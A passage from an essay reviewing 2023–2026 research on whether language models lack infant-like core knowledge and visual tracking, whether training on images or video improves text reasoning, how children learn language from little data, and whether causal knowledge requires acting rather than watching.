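On the abilities from the last stage, o1 did about as well as people or better, but it was 31 points behind them on object permanence and 37 behind on seeing from someone else's position. Other models had a similar profile, and greater size did not remove it. For seven of the nine earlier abilities, accuracy rose significantly less with model size than it did for the last-stage abilities, and on other people's viewpoints larger models did worse than smaller ones. Li and colleagues connect this pattern with Moravec's paradox, and it looks like a clear example.

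The split between early and late is less clean than the table suggests, because some of the assignments to stages are doubtful. The last stage is supposed to begin at about eleven years, but babies can work out which toy a person wants, and use one action as a means to another, before their first birthday. Intuitive physics is in the middle group, though babies have some of it within months. If we moved wanting and tool use to infancy, where there is a good case for putting them, two of o1's best results would be on infant abilities. (The questions are harder than anything a baby faces, so neither placement is quite right.)

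Li and colleagues also asked whether the early abilities support the later ones. If they do, a model that is good at object permanence should tend to be good at mechanical reasoning too. Permanence, spatial layout and the continuity of objects correlated only weakly with most of the later abilities. But most of the 12 abilities predicted a model's scores on 26 public benchmarks, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that core knowledge matters for higher abilities. The two results are hard to reconcile. The benchmarks mostly involve pictures, so a model with better vision would do well on both them and CoreCognition even if neither set of abilities depended on the other.

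A model can also be right for the wrong reason. To check for this, Li and colleagues made a second version of the picture for each of 45 questions, altered so that the same question had the opposite answer, a method they call concept hacking. One original shows a bridge that looks narrower in the distance because of perspective. A model that has merely learned that bridges keep their width will be right about the original and wrong about the altered version. Some models, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals and worse than chance on the altered pictures, while others did the reverse. Most beat chance on both, but unlike people, almost none did equally well on both.

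Li and colleagues conclude that larger models get better at shortcuts but no closer to understanding. Their data don't support so strong a claim, because they found no simple relation between a model's size and its susceptibility to the altered pictures, and 45 pairs is a small sample. They did show that a high score on the ordinary questions could not be trusted.

A smaller result from the same study supports the opposite conclusion. Most changes to the prompt, including the offer of a 200-dollar tip, made no difference, but adding a short description of the concept being tested raised accuracy by more than six points. A sentence or two can't teach a model that hidden objects still exist, so the models must already have had at least some of the knowledge without using it, as they did when rating words for touch and hearing.

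### Puzzles for children

The models in CoreCognition date from 2024 and early 2025. In January 2026, *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 388 picture puzzles based on children's textbooks and standard tests of vision. The tasks include finding two identical figures among many similar ones, following a tangled line from a piece of rubbish to the right bin, and counting the blocks in a stack when some are hidden.

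Sixteen adults averaged 94.1 percent, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7. The researchers also gave 20 of the puzzles to four groups of 20 children, aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most of the models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini beat the three-year-olds but scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds. All the children came from one school, so the exact ages mean little, but it is still surprising, given the models' exam results, that six-year-olds outscored them.

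The test's name, "BabyVision", is a little misleading. Some of the puzzles involve mentally unfolding a cube, which no baby can do and which even the adults got wrong 22 percent of the time. The test measures what schoolchildren find easy, so failing it doesn't show that a model lacks an infant's knowledge.

Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to what they call a verbalization bottleneck. In their view, a model turns the picture into something like a description and then reasons about the description, so it loses whatever words can't easily express. In the rubbish puzzle, Gemini wrote that the line from the plastic cup "curves down and forms the outermost path on the left side". It then switched to another line at a crossing and arrived at the wrong bin. This doesn't affect Chalmers's argument that a picture can be written out in full as numbers, because the trouble comes from describing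 a tangle in ordinary words.

Chen and colleagues then tried to correct this weakness by collecting 1,400 similar puzzles and using reward training on a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Its overall score rose from 13.1 to 17.9 percent. Its score on one kind of pattern completion rose from 23 to 45 percent, but its score on following lines and paths fell from 10.8 to 9.6 percent. They suggest that reward training mainly teaches a model to reason at greater length in words, which does little to help it keep its place on a curve.

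In August 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights. It scored far above every model from January, according to AlphaNeural's *Qwen3.8 27B*. Without this result, the earlier ones would be decent evidence for a deficit that ordinary training can't fix.

| | Date of result | BabyVision score |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | January 2026 | 94.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | January 2026 | 49.7 |
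| GPT-5.2 | January 2026 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | January 2026 | 22.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, writing and running code | August 2026 | 85.6 |

The new model is about a ninth of the size of Alibaba's best model from January and scores three times as high without code. It has no body, and Alibaba achieved the improvement through some combination of data and training methods. It is unclear how general the improvement is. Once a test is public, developers can train models on similar puzzles, and a model could become good at these without becoming good at visual perception in general.

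### Looking more than once

A new test with unfamiliar puzzles is the natural way to find out. Zhang, Tao and colleagues published one, ActiveVision, in *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026). They designed it so that no short description of a picture contains the answer. Twenty dots scattered at random, for example, form 190 pairs, each with its own distance and direction, which is too much to fit in a caption. A program generates the exact shapes, and an image model redraws them as a realistic photograph. The viewer might have to count the separate patches of grassland in an aerial view, or follow a rope through all its crossings and list the labels it passes.

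There are 17 kinds of task, with five pictures of each.

| | Correct, out of 85 | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| People (average of three) | 81.7 | 96.1 |
| Fable 5 as a coding agent | 43 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.5 as a coding agent | 32 | 37.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 as a coding agent | 21 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 5.9 |
| Fable 5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 without the picture | 2 | 2.4 |

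The people needed about half a minute for each picture. When GPT-5.5 had to answer without reasoning first, it also got only two right with the picture, so the picture did not improve its score. Letting it reason at the greatest length raised its score to nine but cost nearly a hundred times as much.

Zhang and colleagues examined the models' errors. When counting, the models stopped too early, and they missed a larger share of the items when there were more to count. When following a path, they usually got lost within the first step or two, and in 18 runs no model completed any of the long walks correctly. When comparing two panels, GPT-5.5 at its higher settings answered every time that nothing had changed.

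Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation based on eye movements. A person doing these tasks keeps looking back at the picture to check a guess. A multimodal model converts the picture into vectors once, and although its later layers can draw on different parts of the picture as it reasons, it doesn't seem to do so reliably. The coding agents were a test of whether tools could make up for this. They could write their own programs to crop, enlarge and measure the picture, then look at the results, and they did far better. They still did badly at following paths, and none ever counted a tangle of loops correctly.

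One of the agents' mistakes is worth following through. The picture showed a network of beads and strands on cobblestones, and the question was how many enclosed regions the strands formed. The agent used a formula that Euler discovered, which for a connected network is

$$\text{regions} = \text{strands} - \text{beads} + 1$$

The agent's program found 67 strands and 56 beads, so the agent answered 12. There were really 77 strands and 68 beads, so the correct answer was 10. The program miscounted because of the cracks between the stones. The agent correctly applied a theorem that few adults could produce, but the counts it used were wrong. It didn't notice that the beads in its own marked-up picture were in the wrong places, which a child might have spotted.

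Similar failures seem to be common. In *VRIQ* (2026), a study of abstract visual puzzles, about 56 percent of the models' failures came from perception alone, 43 percent from perception and reasoning together, and 1 percent from reasoning alone. Reasoning therefore went wrong in 44 percent of the failures, but hardly ever when the model had seen the puzzle correctly. That would be unexpected if the models only appeared to reason.

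ActiveVision is deliberately hard. Zhang and colleagues chose tasks that a single look can't solve, and one mistake in a long list makes the whole answer wrong. The test also has only five pictures of each kind. People had no trouble under the same rules, though. The result also bears on the doubt about BabyVision. Success on one set of visual puzzles evidently carries over poorly to another. Gemini 3 Pro Preview got half of BabyVision right, including 43 percent of the puzzles about following lines, while its successor Gemini 3.1 Pro solved one of 25 path-following tasks in ActiveVision.

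Newer models do better on some visual tasks. In *Vision Evals*, a comparison by the computer-vision software company Roboflow, Gemini 4 Carbon counted the objects in a picture exactly right 90.1 percent of the time. Fable 5 correctly identified what was in the picture in all of Roboflow's recognition tests but solved only three of the 85 ActiveVision items, so a model can be perfect at recognising a landmark and still be very bad at tracing a rope.

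Scale Labs, the testing arm of the data company Scale AI, runs a test of intuitive visual reasoning called Humanity's Sixth Sense, which uses pictures and video. Gemini 4 Argon leads with 55.4, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 53.6, and the margins of error overlap. On Scale's other leaderboards, Gemini 4 Argon scores 99.2 on long software-engineering tasks but 53.2 on a selection of questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Experts wrote those questions to be as hard as possible, so the lower score isn't evidence that the model lacks abilities infants have. A score near 50 on the visual test shows a gap in childlike ability only where ordinary people find the same questions easy.

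### Scientific images

Reading a scientific image takes both perception and expert knowledge. In August 2026, Lau, Udumulla and colleagues introduced VIALS, a test of this with 161 tasks from biology laboratories. They found that models that describe everyday pictures fluently could not interpret scientific images accurately, and attributed this to gaps in both the models' knowledge of the field and their visual reasoning. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) repeated the test in November with newer models, which could write code and use tools to inspect the images. It counted a task as solved only if the model got it right all three times. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64 percent, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent.

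One task shows how differently models can reach an answer. The image shows a gel in which proteins have spread out by size, with a scale along one side. The model has to find spot 22 and say which weight range it falls in. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image and answered correctly without measuring anything. Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured the positions of the scale marks in pixels and calculated that the faint spot was at about 48.7 units and the printed label "22" beside it at about 53. It correctly answered 40 to 50. Grok 4.7 viewed the image 20 times, drew grids and guide lines, and answered 50 to 70, apparently because it had measured the label instead of the spot.

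Some of the models that Artificial Analysis tested have no native vision and had to access the images through code. Once a system has identified which pixels of the gel image are the spot and which are the scale, the rest is arithmetic, which a model that has never received an image can do. The hard part is identifying which grey smudge is the spot, and Grok's error suggests that a model with vision can still get this wrong.

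### Mathematics

None of these weaknesses has held back models' reasoning in words and symbols. According to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, the best models gained 30 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam in one year. In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and the strongest models now prove theorems that mathematicians had left open. Zhang and colleagues note that Fable 5 led most reasoning and coding leaderboards while solving 3.5 percent of ActiveVision. Few people would have thought this combination possible from studying humans alone.

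But the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all train on images, so someone who believes in the foundation could say that the pictures gave them just enough of it. To rule this out, we need a strong reasoner trained on text alone, and such models are hard to identify. For example, the downloadable version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max accepts only text, while the version Alibaba offers as a service also accepts images. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, Alibaba trained it as a vision-language model with 2.4 trillion weights. The downloadable version therefore learned from pictures even though it can't take them as input, so its successes don't show that a model can learn to reason from text alone.

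DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, is a much better case. DeepSeek built it on a text-only model and trained it with rewards to write proofs and find faults in them. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition, a notoriously hard exam for American and Canadian undergraduates, it scored 118 points out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90.

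DeepSeekMath-V2 had never seen a circle, but it solved an Olympiad problem that involves two intersecting circles and asks for a proof that a certain line touches a third. It had presumably read thousands of proofs about circles, and the proof doesn't require a picture because coordinates turn a circle into an equation. The problem it missed is about covering a large square grid with rectangular tiles, which most people would attack by drawing. Nearly all the human contestants missed that problem too, so the failure is not good evidence that the model was held back by lacking the abilities infants have.

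DeepSeekMath-V2 and AlphaProof, which both learned without images, show that a machine can do mathematics at the level of the world's best students without any sensory data except text, and therefore without anything like Piaget's sensorimotor stage.

### A missing foundation, a different order or too little data

Someone who holds that infant abilities are the foundation of reasoning can concede that mathematics doesn't need them and still claim that reasoning about the open world does. Moravec could have made the same reply about checkers. Each new success by models narrows what the claim covers. Software engineering is much more open than checkers, and the best models now complete almost all of the long tasks on Scale's test of it. However, the highest score is only 21 on Scale's Remote Labor Index, which measures whether agents can do many kinds of paid remote work. Agents can fail at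 this work for many reasons, and weak vision is probably one of them when the work involves drawings or layouts.

Supporters of the foundation view also have to specify whether the foundation is knowledge or skill. If it is the knowledge that objects persist and that solid things block each other, text-only models may have much of it, since they can answer questions about jugs and boxes in words, and a test with pictures can't show that they lack it. If it is the skill of tracking a moving cup or tracing a line, the models clearly lacked it as of July 2026. Yet they prove theorems, so that skill can't be necessary for reasoning in general. Zhang and colleagues have the exact coordinates of every shape in their test, so someone could give a model those coordinates as text and ask the same questions. If the model then succeeded, the trouble would be in seeing the shapes, but if it still lost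 track of the rope, the trouble would go beyond vision.

Models may simply learn things in a different order. Children first learn about what their bodies bring them into contact with, while models start with what people write about, which is more often law or algebra than where a ball went. Similarly, Li and colleagues allow that there may be routes to general intelligence unlike the human one, but suspect that core knowledge is so useful that a system on any route would eventually acquire it. The rise in BabyVision scores in 2026 fits this idea well. So does the weak correlation between early and late abilities, which is hard to explain if the late ones depend on the early ones. The ActiveVision results fit less well, because the models tested were already very advanced reasoners and showed little sign of catching up.

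The difference in order could come from a shortage of the right data. Captions name what is in a picture but seldom record how many blades of grass there are or which way a rope turns at its fourth crossing, so a model that learns from captions gets little practice at counting or following lines. If that is the only problem, better data should fix it. The 1,400 extra puzzles that Chen and colleagues used hardly helped with following lines, which counts against the simplest version of this idea, though 1,400 puzzles is very little practice compared with the hours a toddler spends looking at things. Alibaba's later result suggests that training on a larger scale can do much more. Li and colleagues also focus on data, proposing to teach models core knowledge before the main stage of pretraining.

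The models' design may also be at fault. If they lose track of the rope because they convert the picture once and then reason mostly in words, more captions won't help. Chen and colleagues want models that can use the picture as they think, but early attempts have gone poorly. When the researchers asked three image generators to mark the solutions to 280 puzzles on the pictures, the best got 18 percent right overall and solved none of the mazes.

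A shortage of data and a flaw in design seem the likeliest explanations, and both could be at work.

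## Whether training on images and video improves reasoning

If seeing supports reasoning, a model trained on pictures should reason better even on text-only questions. These questions also avoid a problem with the picture tests, which a model can fail by misreading the picture.

### A fair comparison

The ideal experiment would train two networks of the same design and size from random weights, one on text and the other on the same text plus images. It would then test both on the same written questions.

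It is hard to compare a network trained only on text fairly with one that also trains on images. If both train on the same text, the second uses more computation, but if both use the same amount of computation, the second trains on less text. Captions complicate the comparison further, because a network that trains on a photograph captioned "a cup to the left of a plate" may learn about left and right from the caption's text alone.

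A third network would solve most of this. It would train on the same text and captions as the second, but with meaningless filler in place of the pictures, so any difference between the two would come from what the pictures show. Researchers would also have to repeat the experiment with networks of several sizes, because pictures might help only small ones or only large ones.

### Learning words from captions

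Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023), in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, ran a small version of this experiment. They trained networks on 4,300 to 2.1 million images, with captions totaling 64,000 to 32 million words. Some networks received only the captions, and others also received the images. A third group learned to match each image with the words of its caption one at a time, so these networks could not learn which words tend to go together.

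When trained on little data, the networks that matched pictures with single words were better than the text-only ones at judging which words are related and at predicting features of things, such as that elephants are large. With the most data, the text-only networks did as well or better. Pictures helped most with concrete nouns. The picture networks did worse on verbs, probably because a still photograph shows little of an action.

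Pictures added almost nothing when a network also had the whole caption. They helped least in the test closest to reasoning, where the networks had to give a higher probability to a sensible sentence, such as "Wear your shoes", than to an altered one, such as "Eat your shoes". No network trained with pictures did better on this test than its text-only counterpart.

### Four years of BabyLM

The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition to train language models on no more than 100 million words, meant to be comparable to what a child hears. In 2023, one track let entrants add data other than language. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), that track's models tended to do worse than models from a track that allowed only 10 million words.

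The BabyLM Challenge added a track for images and text in 2024. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) describes the rules, which allowed unlimited images but kept the limit of 100 million words. No entry in the track beat the organisers' baseline models.

In 2025 the track had only one entry, BitMar, which also fell short of the baselines. The table gives some scores from *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) for models trained on up to 100 million words. "Human-likeness" measures, among other things, whether the same words are hard for a model and for human readers, and it can be negative.

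| Model | Trained on | Language tasks | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT (best overall version) | Text | 62.7 | 24.2 |
| GPT-2 | Text | 55.4 | 17.1 |
| Flamingo | Text and images | 55.8 | 4.1 |
| GIT | Text and images | 54.7 | 7.6 |
| BitMar | Text and images | 49.0 | −9.3 |

These results do not show that images harm language learning. Half of the words in the organisers' image dataset were captions, so a model trained on it got only half as much conversation, fiction and other ordinary text. The organisers also supplied the images as ready-made vectors, which may have limited what the models could learn from them. In a workshop paper, Ganescu and colleagues beat the baselines with a network that could adjust, word by word, how much it relied on the picture.

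*Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* (2025) found that models trained with images did worse on tests of grammar. It also tested whether averaging their weights with those of a text-only model would restore their performance.

The BabyLM organisers dropped the separate image track for 2026 because it had too few entries and none had beaten the baselines (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). Entrants may still use images in the ordinary tracks, which test models only on text. If images gave a clear advantage at this scale, a team would probably have found it by now, though few have tried.

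### GPT-4 with and without vision

The best-known large-scale comparison is the set of exam results that Chalmers discussed, from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the American bar exam both with and without vision. With vision, it scored 163 instead of 161 on the law school admission test, and 700 instead of 690 on the mathematics part of the SAT. Its score with vision was higher on the AMC 12, a school mathematics competition (60 versus 48), but lower on the easier AMC 10 (30 versus 36).

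Some of the exams contained diagrams, so a model that could see them would have an advantage even if vision hadn't improved its reasoning. OpenAI also published very little about how it trained either version. The results make a large benefit from vision unlikely for GPT-4, but they can't rule out a small one.

### Training on text and images from the start

Better comparisons appeared in 2026. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained one network on 520 billion tokens of text, and others on the same amount of text plus about 520 billion tokens of visual data. The team included LeCun, who has long expected machines to learn things from video that text leaves out.

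Tong and colleagues measured ability in language by perplexity, which is $e^L$, where $L$ is the average loss on text the model has not seen. A perplexity of 13 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Adding video without captions slightly improved perplexity on ordinary web text, while adding captioned images made it slightly worse. They suspect the words in the captions caused this, because the captions that differed most from the ordinary text did the most harm. In a separate comparison, after $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations of training, the multimodal network reached a perplexity of 13.3 on web text and the text-only network reached 13.6.

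These differences are tiny given that the visual data doubled the number of tokens. One reason may be that the model processes text and images with partly separate sets of weights, which keeps images from interfering with language but may also limit how much they can help. Perplexity is also an imprecise measure of reasoning, since most words in most texts are easy to predict without reasoning.

Video did help with a visual task. Tong and colleagues trained networks to predict what a moving robot's camera would see after a given movement. Adding 50 billion tokens of general video to 50 billion tokens of robot navigation data worked better than doubling the navigation data. The evidence therefore gives some support to LeCun's view when the task is predicting the physical world, but very little when it is language.

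*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) tested reasoning more directly. It held text at 250 billion tokens, added up to 75 billion multimodal tokens, and compared networks of six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion weights. The added tokens hardly changed the average score on 16 text benchmarks, but the networks trained on images did better on spatial questions written entirely in words. This advantage was marginal in the two smallest networks and grew substantially with size.

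Zhuang and colleagues found the opposite for word meanings, where the benefit of pictures disappeared as the data grew. Larger networks may be better at connecting images with text. But the networks could also have learned about space from the captions, which the text-only networks were not trained on.

In October 2026, *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the filler control, training networks on the same text and captions but replacing the image vectors with empty padding for some of them. Real images made captions easier to predict, and this benefit grew with the amount of computing. They made no material difference to the lowest loss on ordinary text at a given amount of computing, or to overall language scores. Wu and colleagues also tested spatial reasoning from written descriptions, and conclude that visual content has benefits beyond understanding images.

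*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) looked for the cause of such benefits inside trained models. It identified a direction (a particular combination of numbers) in the models' internal vectors that was associated with vision and language. Removing this direction made the models worse at spatial tasks posed in words, but not at logical tasks. So when the models answer written questions about space, they use something that training on images added or strengthened. In some models, training on images had amplified an existing pattern, which suggests that text had already supplied a weaker version of it.

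These studies support a narrow benefit from training on images and video. Li's claim that language models need something more to reason about space looks right, even when the questions contain no pictures. No comparable benefit has appeared for logic or for language in general. But the controlled comparisons used only networks that are small by current standards, and if the benefit grows with size, it could be larger in the leading models.

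### Adding images later

Many developers train a language model on text first and add images later, which makes the results harder to interpret. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) cites several studies in which the later training lowered scores on text-only tasks, and found a considerable drop in its own models for Basque. Including some text in the later training reduced the drop but did not remove it. A network can lose old abilities as it adjusts its weights to learn new ones, so the images may not be the cause.

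Reward training has given more encouraging results. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that rewarding the Chinese model of that name for solving visual tasks also raised its scores on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two difficult text-only exams, by about two percentage points each. Before attributing the gains to the images, we would need to know whether the same amount of extra training on written problems would have raised the scores as much.

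Training on text alone can also improve reasoning about images. After the French company Mistral gave its reasoning model text-only reward training, the model's score on a hard test in which the question itself appears inside a picture rose by 12 points to 52.1 percent (*Magistral*, 2025). Both results make sense if the training strengthened a way of reasoning that the models could use on any kind of question.

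Models can learn more from the same information when it comes in several formats. In *Multimodal View Training*, Kulshreshtha, Kaswan and colleagues (2026) gave models the same passages as text, as speech and as pictures of the printed words. The share of answers these models later recalled was 15.2 percentage points higher than for models trained only on text. This challenges Chalmers's claim that the format of information shouldn't matter to a powerful enough learner, although he could reply that these learners weren't powerful enough. It isn't evidence that seeing objects helps, because a picture of a sentence about a cup shows what the sentence looks like, not the cup. The advantage probably came from variety in how the passages were presented, and rewording them might provide some of the same benefit.

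### Reading as preparation for seeing

In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested which kinds of text best prepare a network for images. They trained networks of 3 billion weights on 30 billion tokens of text from different sources, then connected each one to a separate image network and trained the pair on captioned pictures and questions about them.

Adding text that contained reasoning, such as computer code, mathematics and science, kept improving results on tests with pictures until it made up about 75 percent of the training data. A small amount of text describing how things look also helped, but adding more soon made no further difference. Among 24 mixtures, the best had about 60 percent reasoning text and 15 percent visual description. It averaged 32.7 percent on 16 such tests, compared with 30.7 percent for a mixture with 50 percent reasoning text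 and 5 percent visual description. The differences are small, and Han and colleagues used a single random starting point for all their runs, so the exact percentages matter less than the general pattern.

They then trained two larger networks on a trillion tokens each. The first used the mixture that had worked best for language, with 20 percent literature and 20 percent code. The second used 2 percent literature and 35 percent code. After both had trained on images, the second scored 38.6 percent on the picture tests and the first scored 37.3 percent. The second was also slightly better at language.

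The results differed between perception and reasoning. When Han and colleagues replaced the image network with two others, training on reasoning text still improved answers to questions that needed inference. Skill at reading charts or recognising objects depended more on the image network and on later training with pictures. This fits the tests in which models often misperceived a scene but reasoned well about it when they saw it correctly.

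Han and colleagues also had another language model judge the networks' explanations of their answers. The share judged sound rose from 4.5 percent with no code in the early training to 9.5 percent with only code. None of the networks was good at visual reasoning, so the finding is best taken as evidence about where that ability comes from in these systems.

These networks acquired a useful part of visual reasoning before they received any images, contrary to the order Piaget described in children. Han and colleagues did not compare training on text first with training on images first, so it doesn't follow that text is the best preparation.

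### Learning from one child's view

Captioned photographs differ from what a baby sees, because the photographer chose the subject, kept it in the frame and described it accurately. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues used more realistic data in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024). An Australian boy called Sam wore a camera on his head for part of each week from the age of 6 to 25 months. The researchers took 61 hours of the video, about one percent of his waking hours in that period, and paired 600,000 frames with 37,500 things that people said to him.

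Their network learned to match each frame with the words spoken at that moment. In the test, it received a word such as "ball" and four pictures from Sam's video, one of which showed a ball. It picked the right picture 61.6 percent of the time across 22 words, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Another network, trained on shuffled pairings of frames and words, scored about 27 percent, so the first had learned from what Sam saw as people spoke.

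The network did this without built-in knowledge of objects or of what speakers intend, which some theories say children need in order to learn words. But its score fell to 34.7 percent when it was tested on 64 words with pictures of isolated objects on a white background. Matching "ball" to a ball is also much simpler than reasoning. And although the network never moved, the camera pointed where Sam turned his head, so his choices helped to select the data.

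Training on more video has not closed the gap between models and children. In *The BabyView Dataset*, Bria Long and colleagues collected 868 hours of head-camera video from children aged six months to three years. Networks improved with more of this video but did worse than networks trained on carefully selected data, especially at vision. This is probably because parents often talk about things that aren't in view, such as lunch or grandma. Current training methods learn poorly from such speech because they depend on words that closely match the picture. *The BabyVLM Workshop* (NeurIPS, 2026) describes a new competition to train multimodal models that learn language as efficiently as infants.

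### Why children need so few words

Children's efficiency is one of the most common arguments that machines need senses. In a 2017 study, Jill Gilkerson and colleagues estimated from recordings that American children hear about 12,300 words a day from adults. At that rate, a child hears 13 million words by the age of three and 58 million by thirteen. Alibaba's Qwen3, released in 2025, trained on 36 trillion tokens. If a token is about three quarters of a word, that is 27 trillion words, or more than 400,000 times as many as the thirteen-year-old has heard. (The makers of the leading American models no longer publish such figures.)

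Part of the difference arises because the model learns more than a child does. Qwen3 covers 119 languages and dialects, along with law, chemistry and programming. A fairer comparison is how much text a model needs to do what a child can do, and that gap depends on the ability. After training on no more than 100 million words, the best BabyLM models choose the grammatical sentence from a pair nearly as often as people do. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* concludes that they have learned real grammatical generalisations. So a model can learn to judge grammar without senses or trillions of words. Holding a conversation is much harder, and no BabyLM model does it as well as a thirteen-year-old.

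*The role of vision in the acquisition of words* (2024), by Erin Campbell, Marisa Casillas and Elika Bergelson, compared the vocabularies of 40 blind children with those of sighted children. The blind children knew much the same kinds of words and, though they varied widely, were about half a year behind on average. Children hear roughly 2 million words in that time. Sight evidently helps at first, as it did with Zhuang and colleagues' smallest datasets, but the delay is far too small for sight to explain why children need trillions fewer words than language models. However, these children had their other senses, as did the blind adults who reasoned about colour.

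The training method clearly matters. GPT-BERT and GPT-2 trained on the same 100 million words in BabyLM, but GPT-BERT scored 7.3 points higher on language tasks. Besides predicting the next token, it learned to fill in hidden tokens using the words on both sides. In 2024, entries that used more computing, often by training on the same text many times, also tended to do better. Children don't hear every sentence dozens of times, but they may replay some of them in memory.

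Social teaching could also reduce the number of words a learner needs, because a parent can respond to what a particular child gets wrong. BabyLM added a track for this in 2025, in which a small model could learn from a larger one. In *Once Upon a Time* (2025), a small model wrote stories and a teacher model scored them for readability, coherence and creativity. A million words of this practice improved the small model's storytelling as much as 410 million words of ordinary next-word prediction. But it made little difference to other abilities, and according to Choshen and colleagues, none of the models in the teaching track beat the best text-only ones. The teacher had also been trained on trillions of words, so the student indirectly got some of the benefit of that data.

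Deaf children whose parents don't sign make up gestures with some of the structure of a language, which suggests that people inherit a bias towards certain structures. Tom McCoy and Tom Griffiths gave a network a bias of this sort in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2025). They first trained it on many small artificial languages, chosen to share features that human languages might have. It could then learn the rules of a new artificial language from only a few examples, and it learned parts of English grammar from ordinary sentences. The network had no senses at any stage, so a suitable initial bias can greatly reduce the data a learner needs even without senses. The experiment doesn't show whether evolution gave children that particular bias.

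Sensory data explains children's knowledge of the world better than it explains their grammar. One BabyLM test asks models to recognise which of two situations makes sense, using everyday knowledge of things like objects and social life. Models trained on 100 million words scored below 60 percent, and guessing would score 50. Much of the knowledge tested is too obvious for people to mention often, but a toddler can learn it by watching. BabyLM models trained on captioned photographs did no better. However, a few million photographs don't show movement or its consequences, which a toddler can observe by, for example, tipping over a full cup.

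## Whether acting teaches what watching and reading cannot

A toddler who pushes over a cup of milk knows what made it fall, while someone who sees a cup fall on video may have to guess. Planning depends on knowing what causes what, so if only acting can teach this, a machine trained only on text and video should plan badly.

### The lamp and the fan

Suppose a hidden timer in a room turns a lamp and a fan on and off together, and keeps them on half the time. Someone who watches the room for a week never sees one on without the other, so the probability that the fan is on when the lamp is lit is 1. The observer might well conclude that the lamp starts the fan, perhaps through a light sensor.

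Then the observer starts switching on the lamp by hand at random moments. This does nothing to the timer, so the fan runs only if the timer happens to be on, which is half the time. In the notation of causal theory, "do" marks something that a person brings about instead of merely seeing:

$$P(\text{fan runs} \mid \text{lamp lit}) = 1 \qquad\qquad P(\text{fan runs} \mid do(\text{lamp lit})) = 0.5$$

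A lit lamp is normally a sign that the timer is on, but not when the observer lit the lamp. The table compares three ways the room could be wired.

| Wiring | Fan runs when the observer sees the lamp lit | Fan runs when the observer switches on the lamp | Lamp is lit when the observer switches on the fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The timer controls both | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The timer controls the lamp, and its light starts the fan | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
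| The timer controls the fan, and the fan powers the lamp | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Watching gives 1 in every row, and would still do so after another year. Switching on the lamp can rule out the light sensor, but the observer also has to switch on the fan to find out whether it powers the lamp.

A chance event can sometimes show an observer what an experiment would have shown. If the lamp's bulb burned out and the fan kept running, a patient observer would learn that the fan doesn't need the lamp.

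### Reading about other people's experiments

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory behind this example, argued in 2018 that a system trained only to fit observed data can learn associations but can't reason about actions or experiments. Language models learn by fitting text, so the argument seems to apply to them.

But some of that text describes experiments. If someone writes "I switched on the lamp at noon and the fan stayed off", a reader learns as much about the lamp as the person who pressed the switch did. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) make this reply to Pearl in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They point out that the experiments in a scientific paper are still experiments, not mere observations, to someone who only reads about them. The reader does need to know that a person switched on the lamp, so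 "At noon the lamp and the fan were both on" would not be enough.

The reply leaves out that a reader cannot choose which experiments are done. Suppose everyone who wrote about the room had tried the lamp switch and nobody had touched the fan. A reader could never tell from their reports whether the fan powers the lamp, but a person in the room could find out in a minute. Reports about one room may also be useless for the room next door if its wiring is different. These gaps matter less for things that many people have studied, since somebody has probably done the obvious experiments and published the results.

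A learner might need to act in order to learn how to find causes, or it might need to act only when it meets something new. The claim that thinking develops through action holds only if the learner also needs to act to learn how to find causes.

### Copying an experimenter

Lampinen and colleagues tested this with a simulated system of five variables, A to E, which affected each other in ways that changed every round. An agent first had five moves to set variables and see how the others changed. Then it had to make one particular variable as large as possible. In training, the agents made no moves of their own and learned only by copying records of an expert program, which tried each variable in turn and then made the best move.

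D never affected E in the training records, even indirectly, but in the test it was an important influence on E, and in the hardest version it was the best variable to change. The agents tried D, detected its effect on E and earned close to the maximum reward, whereas an agent that had memorised which variables matter would have ignored D. Their choices matched the expert's better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating the move that had given the highest value so far or following correlations.

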